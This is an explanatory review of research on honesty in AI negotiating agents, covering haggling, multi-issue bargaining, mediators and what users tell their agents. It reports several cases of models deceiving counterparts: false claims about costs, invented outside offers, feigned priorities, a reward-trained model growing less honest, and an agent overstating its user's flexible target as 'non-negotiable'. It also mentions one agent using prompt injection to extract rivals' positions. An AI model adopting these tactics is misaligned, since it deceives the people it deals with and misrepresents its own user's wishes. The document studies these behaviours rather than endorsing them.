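One of the published conversations contains a plain lie. A seller played by Claude Opus 4.7 had a loaf of bread and a minimum price of $1.32. When the buyer offered $1.50, the seller replied that this "barely covers the flour and time", and in the fourth round it said it couldn't go below $2.30. The buyer paid $2.30, although an even split would have been $1.98. In another conversation, a GPT-5.2 seller of bananas told the buyer its true minimum of $1.20 and still got $1.55, five cents short of an even split.

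Neither the two anecdotes nor the averages can show whether lying helps an agent. When a model bargains with itself, one copy's gain from a lie is the other's loss, so its average gain stays near half no matter how much it lies. All five models averaged about half. The table also contains no honest informed agents to compare with the misleading ones. A proper test would have a truthful agent and a lying agent each negotiate with the same counterpart, with the same opening offers. Miceli-Barone and colleagues leave scripted truthful and deceptive opponents to future work.

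The games were also one-shot, so no agent could lose a reputation or suffer for an earlier lie.

Ignorance may stop being an advantage when the bargaining rules change. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten models take turns instead of making simultaneous offers. In their shortest version, the seller named a price and the buyer could only accept or refuse. All ten models earned more as sellers when they alone knew the buyer's value than when both sides knew only that a worthwhile deal existed. An informed agent apparently has less opportunity to lower its own demands when it makes the only offer.

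### How far to trust the honesty scores

The scores depend on the judge. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a second model, GLM 5.2, rate every conversation again. For the two Claude models and GPT-5.2, it classed 10 to 25 per cent of the informed agents' performances as outright lies, compared with 4 to 7 per cent when GPT-5.2 was the judge. One of the researchers also rated 20 conversations by hand, and was stricter than both of these judges and a third, Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.2's scores matched the researcher's exactly only 27 per cent of the time, and Claude Fable 5's matched 56 per cent of the time. The judges had disagreed on most of these 20 conversations, so agreement is presumably better in general.

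GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 nevertheless ranked the study's sixteen experiments by honesty in almost the same order. It is fairly safe to conclude that informed agents misled their counterparts and that Claude Opus 4.7 was the least honest of the five, but how often any of them lied is much less certain.

### Training an agent for profit

A company that sells negotiating agents would probably train them to get good prices. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to do this using reinforcement learning. The reward was the share of the gain that the model captured, or zero if there was no deal. It neither favoured nor penalised honesty.

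The model first trained as a buyer, against an untrained seller that didn't know the buyer's limit. The price moved in the buyer's favour by about 45 per cent of the available gain, and the buyer's honesty score fell by 0.35. When the model trained as a seller, it moved the price by 35 or 47 per cent of the gain, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72. With the method that reduced honesty more, the seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on the typical deal. Because the trained sellers bargained aggressively, their deal rates fell by 13 and 28 percentage points, but they still came out ahead overall.

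Before training, Qwen3-8B scored about 2, meaning it mostly kept quiet about its limit without misleading anyone. The least honest trained seller scored roughly 1.3. The commercial models in the earlier trials scored about the same without any such training, although the comparison is rough because the set-ups differed.

This is the best evidence so far that rewarding profit makes an agent less honest. It is weaker evidence that the dishonesty earned the profit, because training changed the agents' offers as well as their messages. Removing the messages partly separates their effects. One of the two trained buyers lost nearly all of its price advantage when it couldn't write to a seller who didn't know its limit. The other got about the same price with or without messages. Without messages, the most aggressive seller's deal rate against buyers who didn't know its limit fell from 76 to 30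 per cent, though it kept its high prices in the few deals it still closed. Even where messages clearly helped, the experiment doesn't show whether the false ones did, because it removed the true ones too.

The judge may also have scored offers for honesty, not just statements. In one example, a trained agent selling salt with a limit of $4.52 asked for $7.00 and wrote only that it wanted a fair price that would benefit both parties. It scored 0 for honesty. The study prints only the first of the two rounds, so the agent may have lied later, but the printed message contains no false statement about its limit. Opening very high is hard bargaining, and a scale that counts it as lying would overstate how much the training reduced honesty.

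Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained one model to play both roles against itself. Prices shifted in the seller's favour, the agents closed fewer deals, and total welfare fell by up to 14 per cent of the available gain. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 or 0.43. Each user would want an agent trained this way if the other side's agent stayed the same, but two such agents leave less to share. The sealed-offer game has the same structure, since each side would like to be the only one shading its offer.

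All of this training used one small model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and larger models might respond differently. The price effects had the same direction for goods worth up to $10,000, so they aren't limited to cheap groceries.

### Hard offers without false words

Other experiments suggest that an agent can do well through its offers alone. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models, keeping binding offers separate from chat. The model with the largest share of the gain also had the highest rate of agreement. It opened far from its limit and then conceded enough to close. A cautious model that conceded quickly had the smallest share and the lowest rate of agreement as a buyer.

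An agent can do all of this without making a false statement. But Bergemann and colleagues scored only the offers, not whether the messages were true, so the successful model may have been lying as well. Their results show that shading through offers works, but not what an agent would lose by refusing to lie in its messages.

The same goes for most of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). In its baseline experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conducted 2,160 negotiations over a supply contract. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. The agents agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gain, but they needed almost three rounds where theory predicts 1.25.

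The split of the gain depended heavily on which company made the model. When each model bargained with itself, buyers got an average of 40 per cent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. These differences reflect how the models make and accept offers, and don't measure honesty. Removing messages raised the buyer's share for GPT-5-mini from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent, but Liang and Xu don't report whether the messages had been true.

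One part of the study, its treatment of patience, does bear on misreporting. Each agent's instructions gave both sides' patience as a number, where 0.9 means that a deal one round later is worth 90 per cent as much. These numbers accounted for 90 per cent of the variation that the design produced in how the two sides split the gain. Liang and Xu point out that a firm can set its agent's patience to whatever it likes, regardless of what delay costs the firm, and they treat this as a configuration choice.

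That description seems fair if the agent merely acts patiently. But in the experiment, the counterpart also received the number. A firm that urgently needs the goods but has its agent announce a patience of 0.9 is misreporting how much delay matters to it. A real supplier would have plenty of reason to doubt that figure, but the experimental counterparts had none because it came with their own instructions.

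### Invented offers and false costs

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested four small OpenAI models in negotiations over the sale of a house, with 100 negotiations per model. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. o4-mini invented an outside offer or similar alternative 7 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for people in the same scenario. With numbers this small, the difference between models and people could be chance. An invented alternative is a false claim about a fact, which even defenders of bluffing about price limits don't excuse.

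As sellers, three of the same four models also often revealed their minimum price early, although their instructions forbade it. Two of those three had median sale prices of $225,000 and $226,300, while people settled at $230,000. It's unclear whether this honesty lowered their prices, because GPT-4o-mini, which didn't often reveal its minimum in conversation, also sold at $225,000. The models were poor negotiators in other ways too, and buyers nearly always opened at the seller's minimum whether or not they had heard it.

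Erdogan and colleagues report the clearest false statement about a limit. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had an item that cost it 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, valued the item at 26.6. Neither was shown the other's figure. When the buyer offered 25, the seller calculated in its private notes that it would make a profit of 2.6 and decided to push for more. It then told the buyer that 25 was below its cost.

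The buyer concluded in its own notes that the cost was probably a little above 25, and raised its offer to 26. The seller's claim may have raised the offer by 1. But the seller had only one message left, in which it could accept or refuse. It refused, saying that 26 was also below its cost, so both sides got nothing. Accepting would have earned the seller 3.6.

The seller could have avoided this loss by accepting the profitable offer it had, so this isn't the kind of loss that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem makes unavoidable. Perhaps it reread its own earlier claim in the conversation and treated it as true. Erdogan and colleagues warn that the example doesn't establish that the seller intended to deceive, or that the false claim caused the buyer to raise its offer. Claude Sonnet 5 also made simpler mistakes in these trials. It tried 13 times to accept a price that was worse for it than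 no deal, and in 11 of those cases its own written explanation had recommended refusing. A user whose agent misstates a limit is therefore relying on the agent to keep track of the true one until the last offer arrives.

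## Bargaining over several issues at once

Rowan's agent and Celine's agent haggled only over the price, so each extra dollar for one user was a dollar less for the other. A second issue could have let both users gain. Suppose the bike has a broken latch that Rowan would have to pay a shop $25 to fix, but that Celine could fix with $5 worth of effort. If Celine fixes it and Rowan pays $15 more for the bike, each of them is $10 better off.

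Exchanges like this work because the two sides care about the issues to different degrees, so each can concede something that matters little to it and get something that matters more. But somebody has to notice the difference, and people often don't notice even when they want the same thing. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 studies, which found that in one in five agreements, the two sides wanted the same outcome on an issue and still didn't choose it.

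An agent can share its user's priorities without revealing the user's limit, because priorities only describe how the issues compare. If Rowan's agent says "We care more about the latch than about the collection date," Celine's agent learns that it could offer a concession on the latch in return for one on the date, but not how much Rowan would pay for the bike.

Revealing priorities still carries some risk. If Rowan's agent adds that the repair is worth $25, Celine's agent can ask $24 for it. Yang and Nyarko point out that the side that discloses bears all the risk of exploitation but shares the gains with the other side.

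### When both sides lie to a mediator

Suppose two colleagues, A and B, have to share a parking space and a private office for 30 days. Each divides 100 points between the two according to how much each matters to them. A gives 80 points to the parking space and 20 to the office, while B gives 30 to the parking space and 70 to the office. If they split both equally, each gets 50 points. If A takes the parking space and B takes the office, A gets 80 and B gets 70.

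They let a program act as mediator. It collects each user's weights from their agent, then divides the days to maximize the product of the reported gains. John Nash proposed this rule in 1950, and *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) surveys later work on it. Claiming to care ten times as much about everything doesn't help an agent, because it multiplies every product by ten and the same division still has the largest one. An agent can gain only by misstating how much its user cares about one issue relative to another.

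If both agents are honest, A gets the parking space and B the office, for a product of 80 × 70 = 5,600. Now suppose A's agent claims 40 for the parking space and 60 for the office, while B's agent tells the truth. A still gets the parking space, because it still seems to matter relatively more to A than to B. But A now appears to gain only 40 from it, so the program adds part of the office. If A gets a share *y* of the office, the product is:

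(40 + 60*y*) × 70(1 − *y*)

This is largest when *y* is 1/6, or 5 days. A's true gain is then 80 + 20/6, about 83.3, and B's is 70 × 5/6, about 58.3.

B's agent can use the same trick by claiming 60 for the parking space and 40 for the office. If A gets a share *x* of the parking space, the product is 80*x* × (100 − 60*x*), which is largest when *x* is 5/6. B then gets the whole office and 5 days of parking, worth 75, and A gets 66.7. If both agents tell these lies, A appears to want mainly the office and B mainly the parking space, so each gets the one it values less for the whole month.

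| A's claim (parking, office) | B's claim (parking, office) | What A gets | What B gets | True value to A | True value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: 80, 20 | True: 30, 70 | Parking, 30 days | Office, 30 days | 80 | 70 |
| False: 40, 60 | True: 30, 70 | Parking, 30 days; office, 5 days | Office, 25 days | 83.3 | 58.3 |
| True: 80, 20 | False: 60, 40 | Parking, 25 days | Office, 30 days; parking, 5 days | 66.7 | 75 |
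| False: 40, 60 | False: 60, 40 | Office, 30 days | Parking, 30 days | 20 | 30 |

Each side gains from these lies only if the other is honest. A's agent gains 3.3 by lying if B's agent is honest, but loses 46.7 if B's agent lies too. It should therefore lie only if it thinks the chance that B's agent is lying is below about 7 per cent. For B's agent, the threshold is 15 per cent. In haggling over one price, by contrast, shading is still the best reply to a counterpart who shades.

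This rule also gives an honest agent some protection, because its user always gets at least 50, whatever the other side claims. If A's reported gain were below 50, shifting everything slightly towards A would raise A's gain by a larger percentage than it lowered B's. The product would rise, so the program would have chosen that division instead.

A's agent can gain more for A with a bigger lie if it knows B's weights exactly. Claiming weights of 31 and 69, almost the same as B's, would get A about 85.5 and leave B with 50.7. But if the agent went slightly further and claimed 29 and 71, A would lose the parking space and get part of the office, worth about 14.3.

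### Distorted utilities

Economists have studied lies about preferences in bargaining since the 1970s. In the simplest case, two sides divide a single thing. Everyone knows that both want more of it, so they can misstate only the intensity of their preferences. Nash's bargaining rule gives less to the more risk-averse side.

In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate a tariff between 0 and 1. The country wants a high tariff and the Union a low one. If each side values every step equally, the rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If the country is risk-averse, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, reporting this honestly lowers the tariff to 1/3. The country can still get 1/2 by hiding its risk aversion.

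Kıbrıs credits Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian with proving in 1979 that each side's dominant strategy is to claim the least risk aversion the rule allows. When the two sides divide a single good, both do this and each gets half. In this case, a risk-averse user would do worse with an honest agent, getting less than half.

With several goods, the agents can also lie about which one they prefer, and no single claim is best against every counterpart. More encouragingly, Sobel (1981) proved in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* that any division that a market with equal budgets could produce from people's true preferences can also be an equilibrium of the reporting game, even though the reports are false. In such a market, A and B would buy days at fixed prices instead of reporting weights. If the parking space and the office cost the same, and each colleague could afford exactly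 one, A would buy the parking space and B would buy the office.

For example, both agents could claim to value the parking space and the office equally, at 50 each. Many divisions then tie for the largest product. If the tie-breaking rule gives A the parking space and B the office, the result is the same as under honesty, and neither agent can improve on it. B's claim guarantees B at least 30 days in total, so A can get at most 30, and A's best use of them is to park.

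This works only if each agent anticipates the other's claim and the tie-breaking rule happens to suit their true priorities. Other equilibria are less even. If both agents claim 60 for the parking space and 40 for the office, A can end up with 66.7 and B with 75. Agents that can't predict each other may end up with 20 and 30.

### Pretending to want something

In the examples above, agents lied about their weights on a form. In conversation, an agent can feign interest in something and later give it up in exchange for something it wants. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues observed this in small neural networks in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). The researchers paid crowdworkers to hold 5,808 negotiations by text over collections of books, hats and balls. The whole collection was worth 10 points to each person, but the two valued the items differently, and neither could see the other's values. Both got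 nothing if they failed to agree.

Lewis and colleagues first trained a network to imitate these conversations, then trained a version of it to score points by negotiating with the imitator. Their most competitive system also simulated how the conversation might continue after each of several possible messages and sent the message with the highest expected score.

The researchers found many cases in which the system pretended to want an item that was worthless to it so that it could later "compromise" by giving it up. In the example they printed, only the two hats were worth anything to the system. It first offered the human a ball in exchange for the hats and all four books. When the human refused, it asked for just the hats, and the human agreed. The system scored 10 points and the human 6.

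Lewis and colleagues call this deception, and note that nobody designed the system to do it. In this example, however, the system's first offer implied that it valued the books, but it never said so, and its later statement that it needed the hats was true. The researchers didn't test whether feigned interest improved the scores.

When the system negotiated with the imitator, it averaged 8.3 points to the imitator's 4.2. It did less well against people, reaching a deal in only 57 per cent of negotiations, compared with 77 per cent for the imitator. Many people preferred getting nothing to giving in. If failed negotiations count as zero, the system averaged 4.6 points against people, slightly below the imitator's 4.7.

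*The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) works out how an agent should lie to an honest person who wants a fair deal. The agent should tell the "fixed-pie lie", pretending to have the same priorities as the other person. A's best claim in the parking example, 31 and 69, is very close to this lie. It is easy to believe because people tend to assume that the other side wants the same things they do. The honest person then accepts half of what everything is worth to them, without realising that both sides could have had more.

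Gratch and colleagues tested whether people would fall for an agent's lies about its priorities by having 75 participants read an imaginary negotiation over a basket of fruit. The agent always made the same unequal offer, but said different things about its priorities. The offer was acceptable to 88 per cent of participants when the agent falsely claimed to share their priorities, 58 per cent when it told the truth, and 56 per cent when it asked about their priorities without revealing its own. Participants also rated the offer as fairer when the agent lied (3.7 out of 5) than when it told the truth (2.8).

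The lie therefore made an unequal offer easier to accept. The study didn't test a fairer offer from an honest agent, so it doesn't show that honesty is a bad strategy.

The agent must also find out the other person's priorities before it can copy them, and people expect some information in return. If it lies too early by pretending to like apples best, and then learns that the other person likes them least, it has to accept the apples or admit the lie. In simulations where the agent did not know the other person's priorities at the start, honesty sometimes did better than either of the two lying strategies.

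Gratch and colleagues suggest testing a suspicious claim with a reversed offer. Suppose A's agent has claimed weights of 40 for the parking space and 60 for the office days, and is about to get A the parking space plus 5 days in the office. B's agent could offer A 25 days in the office and no parking space instead. If the claim were true, both deals would be worth 50 to A. But A's real gain would fall from 83.3 to 16.7, so A's agent has to refuse, which suggests that it lied. The offer is risky for B, who would get only 41.7 if A's agent accepted.

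An agent can also misrepresent its priorities with few outright falsehoods. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) gives an example in which two agents, one of them instructed to deceive, negotiate for countries that share a river. The deceptive agent's country cared most about irrigation, but the agent convinced the other side that its main concern was hydropower, which was the other side's top priority, and came out ahead. The conversation scored only 0.2 on a count of falsehoods, but 0.72 on a measure of how far the other side's beliefs had strayed from the truth. An instruction not to say anything false might not have prevented this deception.

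### What models do with the other side's priorities

Some recent models are good at finding exchanges that benefit both sides. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of MBA students negotiating a job offer with several terms against two copies of the same model doing the same task. The students achieved 87 per cent of the largest possible joint gain on average. GPT-5 achieved 96 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75 per cent. With extra software that made the models track the counterpart's preferences and plan each round, Claude improved to 90 per cent and Gemini to 86 per cent.

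Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also beat the students. Zhu and colleagues report a lie rate of about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, but rates in the single digits or low double digits for xAI's models, which include Grok. A model evidently doesn't need to lie often to find good exchanges. But joint gains don't show whether a lie helps the agent that tells it.

If a counterpart can't exploit what it learns, an agent loses little by revealing its user's priorities. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with negotiations over ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date and warranty. The model Qwen3-235B negotiated for both sides, with 100 trials in each of four conditions. Some agents received a summary of which terms were critical, important or flexible for the counterpart, along with advice to use this as leverage and never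 to concede anything without getting something in return.

The informed agents understood the information, and by the middle of a negotiation the buyers identified the seller's main priorities in their reasoning with an accuracy above 0.7. But informed agents often gave the other side what it wanted without getting anything they valued in return. Telling only the seller about the buyer's priorities lowered the seller's average score from 0.446 to 0.402 and raised the buyer's from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is no deal and 1 is the agent's ideal outcome. Miceli-Barone and colleagues likewise found that informed agents didn't get better prices when they haggled over a single item.

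The buyer's higher average when the seller knows its priorities may not be a real benefit, because the averages appear to cover only completed deals and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 22 per cent. If failures count as zero, the buyer averages about 0.57 when the seller is uninformed and 0.56 when it is informed. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer still gained after this correction, from about 0.57 to 0.64.

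In either case, the buyer lost little or nothing by revealing its true priorities. Both models are well behind today's best, though, and a stronger counterpart might exploit the same information. The experiment also didn't test false priorities, so it can't show whether lying would have worked better.

Requiring agents to name a concession and a demand in return before every offer didn't solve the problem. With both sides informed, this raised the failure rate from 13 to 20 per cent and didn't make the deals more efficient. In one case, the buyer offered a larger down payment in return for a higher trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back down. Each proposal made sense alone, but the exchange brought the two sides no closer to agreement.

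An agent's manner also affects whether it gets a deal. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over chairs, tables, rental contracts and jobs. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pursuing the agent's own interests).

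Warm agents earned more points overall in the negotiations with several issues because they reached agreement more often, though they earned fewer points in the deals they completed. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but more often failed to reach one. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives.

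Warmth and honesty are separate traits. Gratch and colleagues designed their lying agent to seem nice, and an agent can be blunt without saying anything false. The competition didn't measure whether agents reported their priorities truthfully, but its results suggest that an agent can do well without sharing everything. The agent that earned the most points in negotiations over several issues had instructions to analyse both sides' priorities beforehand and to hide that analysis from its counterpart.

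### Confiding in a neutral model

If revealing priorities to the counterpart is risky, both sides can confide in a neutral third party. In 1985, Howard Raiffa proposed doing this after they have made a deal. The third party talks to each side in private and suggests a replacement deal, which takes effect only if both accept it.

Yang and Nyarko tested this with a language model as the third party. They recruited 344 people to negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, the first agreement was final. In the other half, GPT-4.1, which had no access to the negotiators' confidential instructions, interviewed each person for three minutes after the deal and then proposed new terms.

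Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs (87 per cent). The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs, and all of them added other terms, such as a payment date or help with the transfer. Only 16 per cent of the pairs' original agreements included any terms besides price. Participants who used the intermediary rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for the others.

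Yang and Nyarko argue that people can safely be more open once they have agreed on a price. Suppose the buyer needs the domain quickly for a product launch. Before they agree on a price, the seller could use that deadline to demand more money. Afterwards, the buyer can safely reveal it, and the seller can admit to wanting a quick sale too. Yang and Nyarko cite a procurement experiment in which suppliers knew which location the buyer preferred. Before the auction that set the price, 42 per cent of suppliers recommended that location. Afterwards, 94 per cent of winning suppliers did.

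The study is good evidence that people like these proposals, but weaker evidence that they benefit from them, because Yang and Nyarko measured satisfaction, not the value of the deals. They acknowledge that people may simply have enjoyed the extra attention or the promise of a "win-win" offer. They also didn't check whether participants told the intermediary the truth.

Confidentiality stops the counterpart from exploiting what an agent reveals, but the agent may still have a reason to lie, because a false report can influence the mediator's proposal. In the parking example, lying would have worked just as well if the mediator had kept every report secret. The seller who wants a quick sale could call it an inconvenience and get another term in return for agreeing to it.

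Being able to refuse a proposal doesn't remove the temptation to misreport either. Suppose A and B first agree to share the parking space and the office equally, so that each gets 50. They then report their weights to the mediator, which now maximises the product of their reported improvements over that deal. If both are honest, A still gets 80 and B still gets 70. If only A lies, claiming weights of 40 and 60, A gets 84.5 and B gets 54.2. B accepts because this is better than 50. If only B lies, claiming weights of 60 and 40, A gets 58.3 and B gets 78.1.

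If both lie, the mediator again proposes giving each of them the wrong thing. This time they refuse and keep 50 each, instead of getting 20 and 30. The right to refuse protects them from the worst result, but it also makes lying less risky. A's agent now gains on average by lying if it thinks the chance that B's agent is lying is below 35 per cent, up from about 7 per cent. For B's agent, the threshold rises from 15 to 66 per cent.

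An intermediary can reduce the temptation by not compensating people for what they claim to give up. GPT-4.1 came fairly close to this by almost always leaving the price unchanged, though it could still trade other terms against each other. But withholding compensation rules out exchanges like the latch repair, where Celine needs the extra $15 to make the work worthwhile.

All the negotiators in Yang and Nyarko's experiment were people. An AI agent told to get the best possible deal might treat the interview as another negotiation and exaggerate. It might also attack the intermediary. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, one of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection (text that a model mistakes for instructions) to make its counterparts reveal their bargaining positions. An intermediary would be an even more tempting target because it knows both sides' priorities.

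## What users tell their agents, and what the agents infer

In practice, an agent relies on its user to tell it how much they care, though the examples so far have mostly assumed that it knows. Rowan tells his agent what a bike is worth to him, and the agent uses that to decide what to bid or what to tell Celine's agent. Rowan's report and his agent's report can each be false, but a rule that agents must be honest with others covers only the agent's report.

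### Honesty with an agent that shades

The revelation principle, which also underlies the limits on haggling, connects the two reports. The argument again uses a mediator that asks everyone for their true values and then makes the moves people with those values would make in equilibrium. If the others are truthful, Rowan can't gain by reporting a false value, because the mediator would only make a move for him that he could have made himself, and his equilibrium move was already at least as good.

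An AI agent can do this work for its user. Suppose Celine sells her bike in the three-bidder auction described earlier, where the winner pays their own bid and each bidder does best by bidding two thirds of their value. Each of the user's two rivals may value the bike at anything from $0 to $100. The table compares an agent that bids two thirds of the figure its user gives it with one that must bid the full figure.

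| What Rowan tells the agent | Shading agent's bid | Rowan's expected gain | Unaltered bid | Rowan's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $95 (true) | $63.33 | $28.58 | $95 | 0 |
| $80 | $53.33 | $26.67 | $80 | $15 |
| $63.33 | $42.22 | $21.17 | $63.33 | $28.58 |

Rowan should tell his agent the truth if it shades and lie if it doesn't. Millions of people have used a simple agent that shades. eBay's *Automatic bidding* explains that a bidder enters the highest price they would pay, and eBay bids only enough to keep them in the lead. If Rowan enters $95 and his closest rival stops at $60, he pays about $61.

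*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) proves a general version. The most a user can gain by lying to the agent equals the difference between the best result that any report could have led the agent to produce and the result of a truthful report. This difference is zero if the agent already does the best thing for its user that a report could make it do, and Dube calls such an agent loyal.

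Dube also had 25 language models bid for a client against a single rival, with instructions to maximise the client's expected gain. Seventeen bid half the value they were told, up to a ceiling, which is the best bid in that setting. Dube then applied a cap that shrank every bid above 40. For a client who truthfully reported a value of 200, the cap reduced the bid from 100 to 64, but the client could restore it to 100 by claiming a value of 380. With the cap in place, clients of all 25 models could gain by exaggerating to their own agent.

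The principle takes the rivals' strategies as given. But agents that learn from repeated play respond to one another, which can make it worth lying even to an agent that is trying to serve its user. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives the example of two firms whose agents decide how much to produce. If only one firm understates its costs to its agent, that agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the firm's profit rises by 12.5 per cent. If both firms lie strategically, each earns 28 per cent less profit than if both had been truthful.

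Learning agents can reverse the usual advice about auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan's *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) considers a long series of second-price auctions for an item worth 0.5 to one user and 0.4 to another. If both tell their agents the truth, the second user always loses. If the second user claims a value of 1, their agent always wins and pays only about 0.27 on average. The first user's agent loses with every bid up to 0.5, so it never learns to bid close to that value. But in first-price auctions, these agents tend to settle on a price near the second-highest value, and users do best by telling them the truth.

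### Where the misreport goes

A rule requiring agents to pass on their users' figures unaltered works like Dube's cap. It changes what the agent does with a truthful report, but a user can still get the best bid by lying. In the bike auction, the bid is $63.33 with or without the rule, which only changes whether Rowan or his agent came up with it.

Honesty doesn't require a rule that strict, since a low bid asserts nothing about value unless the form requires the bidder to state it. A narrower rule could forbid only false statements. Rowan could still evade it by telling his agent that his limit is $70. His agent would then say in good faith, "Rowan can't go above $70," and Celine's agent would hear the same falsehood as before.

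But this lie costs Rowan more than a bluff by a well-informed agent would. An agent that knows his limit is $95 can claim it is $70 and still accept $80, but one that believes the limit is $70 will walk away, and Rowan will lose a deal worth $15 to him. He could tell it to check with him before giving up, but then he would have to stay involved. A ban on false statements by agents would therefore probably prevent some misreports and lead users to make others themselves, by lying to their agents. There seems to be no evidence yet on how many users would do this.

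An agent that never states a limit would give Rowan less reason to lie to it. Dube shows that users do best by telling their agent the truth if the agent always picks the best action for them from a fixed set. Making offers and declining to answer can form such a set. But the set isn't fixed if it includes any statement the agent believes, because Rowan changes what the agent believes by lying to it.

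### Users who simply tell the truth

Many people will answer their agent's questions without thinking about strategy. In the auction above, such users expect to gain $28.58 if the agent bids below the figure they give it, and nothing if it passes that figure on. The stricter rule therefore most hurts people who are honest with their own agents, and hardly affects those who know to name $63.

School admissions raise a similar problem, because families can gain under the Boston rule by misstating their first choice. *Leveling the Playing Field* models a city in which some families report sincerely and others strategically, and shows that the sincere ones in effect lose priority to the strategic ones. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, find that sincere families aren't always worse off. In large markets where many pupils have equal priority, many sincere students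 prefer the Boston rule to deferred acceptance, and some groups may benefit from being sincere if others know that they are. By contrast, if Rowan bids truthfully through an agent that can't shade, winning at $95 brings no gain, whoever the rivals are.

### How much to tell an AI representative

A user can also influence an agent by telling it less. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) models two people, Alice and Bob, who each have an AI representative and are choosing a weekend activity on a scale from quiet to lively. Each AI starts with the same guess about what people like, set at 0. The more Alice reveals, the closer her AI's estimate moves from 0 to her true preference, but revealing more takes more effort, and revealing everything would take infinite effort. The group's decision is the average of the two estimates. Each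 person wants the decision to be close to their own preference and wants to spend little effort.

With the cost function that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, suppose Alice and Bob both want 3. Each reveals enough to move their AI two thirds of the way, and the decision is 2. It falls short of what they both want because each relies partly on the other's effort. If Alice wants 3 and Bob wants −3, each moves their AI eight ninths of the way, and the decision is 0, halfway between them. The model's main result is that people reveal more, though never everything, when they are on opposite sides of the AI's initial guess than when they are on the same side, because each has to counteract the other.

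Alice and Bob can't lie in this model. If they could, the averaging rule would reward exaggeration. With Bob's representative at −3, Alice could get exactly what she wants by making hers state 9. Chen and colleagues compare their results with a group that meets in person, but they assume its members state their preferences fully and truthfully, so that comparison leaves out exaggeration too. The model also gives both people the same loss for the same distance from their ideal, so it covers what they want but not whether one of them cares more. It is purely theoretical, so it's unclear whether real users would hold back in this way.

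### Guesses that sound like facts

Even when a user is completely honest, the agent may misunderstand them, or have so little information that it has to guess. In Project Deal, Anthropic interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes, and afterwards nobody could correct their agent. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

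The agent had apparently judged his taste very well, but it either didn't know that he already owned the same snowboard or didn't take that into account. A second copy is usually worth much less than the first. If the agent had told the seller that he would love the board, it would have been sincere but probably wrong about how much the purchase mattered to him, and the seller couldn't have known that the claim was an inference.

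Agents can also overstate preferences that users have described accurately. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. Agents either had their user's exact preferences in their instructions or had to learn them by talking to a user played by another model. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 2.92 per cent of runs without a user and 17.35 per cent of runs with one. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to make up a firmer limit, but the agent then told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

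This kind of overstatement had almost no relation to how well the user did (a correlation of 0.08). That is weak evidence about whether overstating helps, since agents may have done it mostly in difficult negotiations, but it gives users little reason to want their agents to overstate.

### Did instructions to bargain hard help?

Users can also tell an agent how to bargain, and Project Deal provides some evidence on whether this matters. Some employees asked for a friendly approach, while one told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude read the interviews and judged which participants had asked for aggression. Their items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.43). Buyers who had asked for aggression paid 56 cents more on average, which was also not statistically significant.

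Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more. Almost all of this difference came from the asking prices those sellers had named in their interviews, which were about $26 higher on average. The figures users gave their agents seem to have mattered more than the tone they requested. But some sellers may have named high prices simply because they had better things to sell, so inflating a figure might not raise the sale price.

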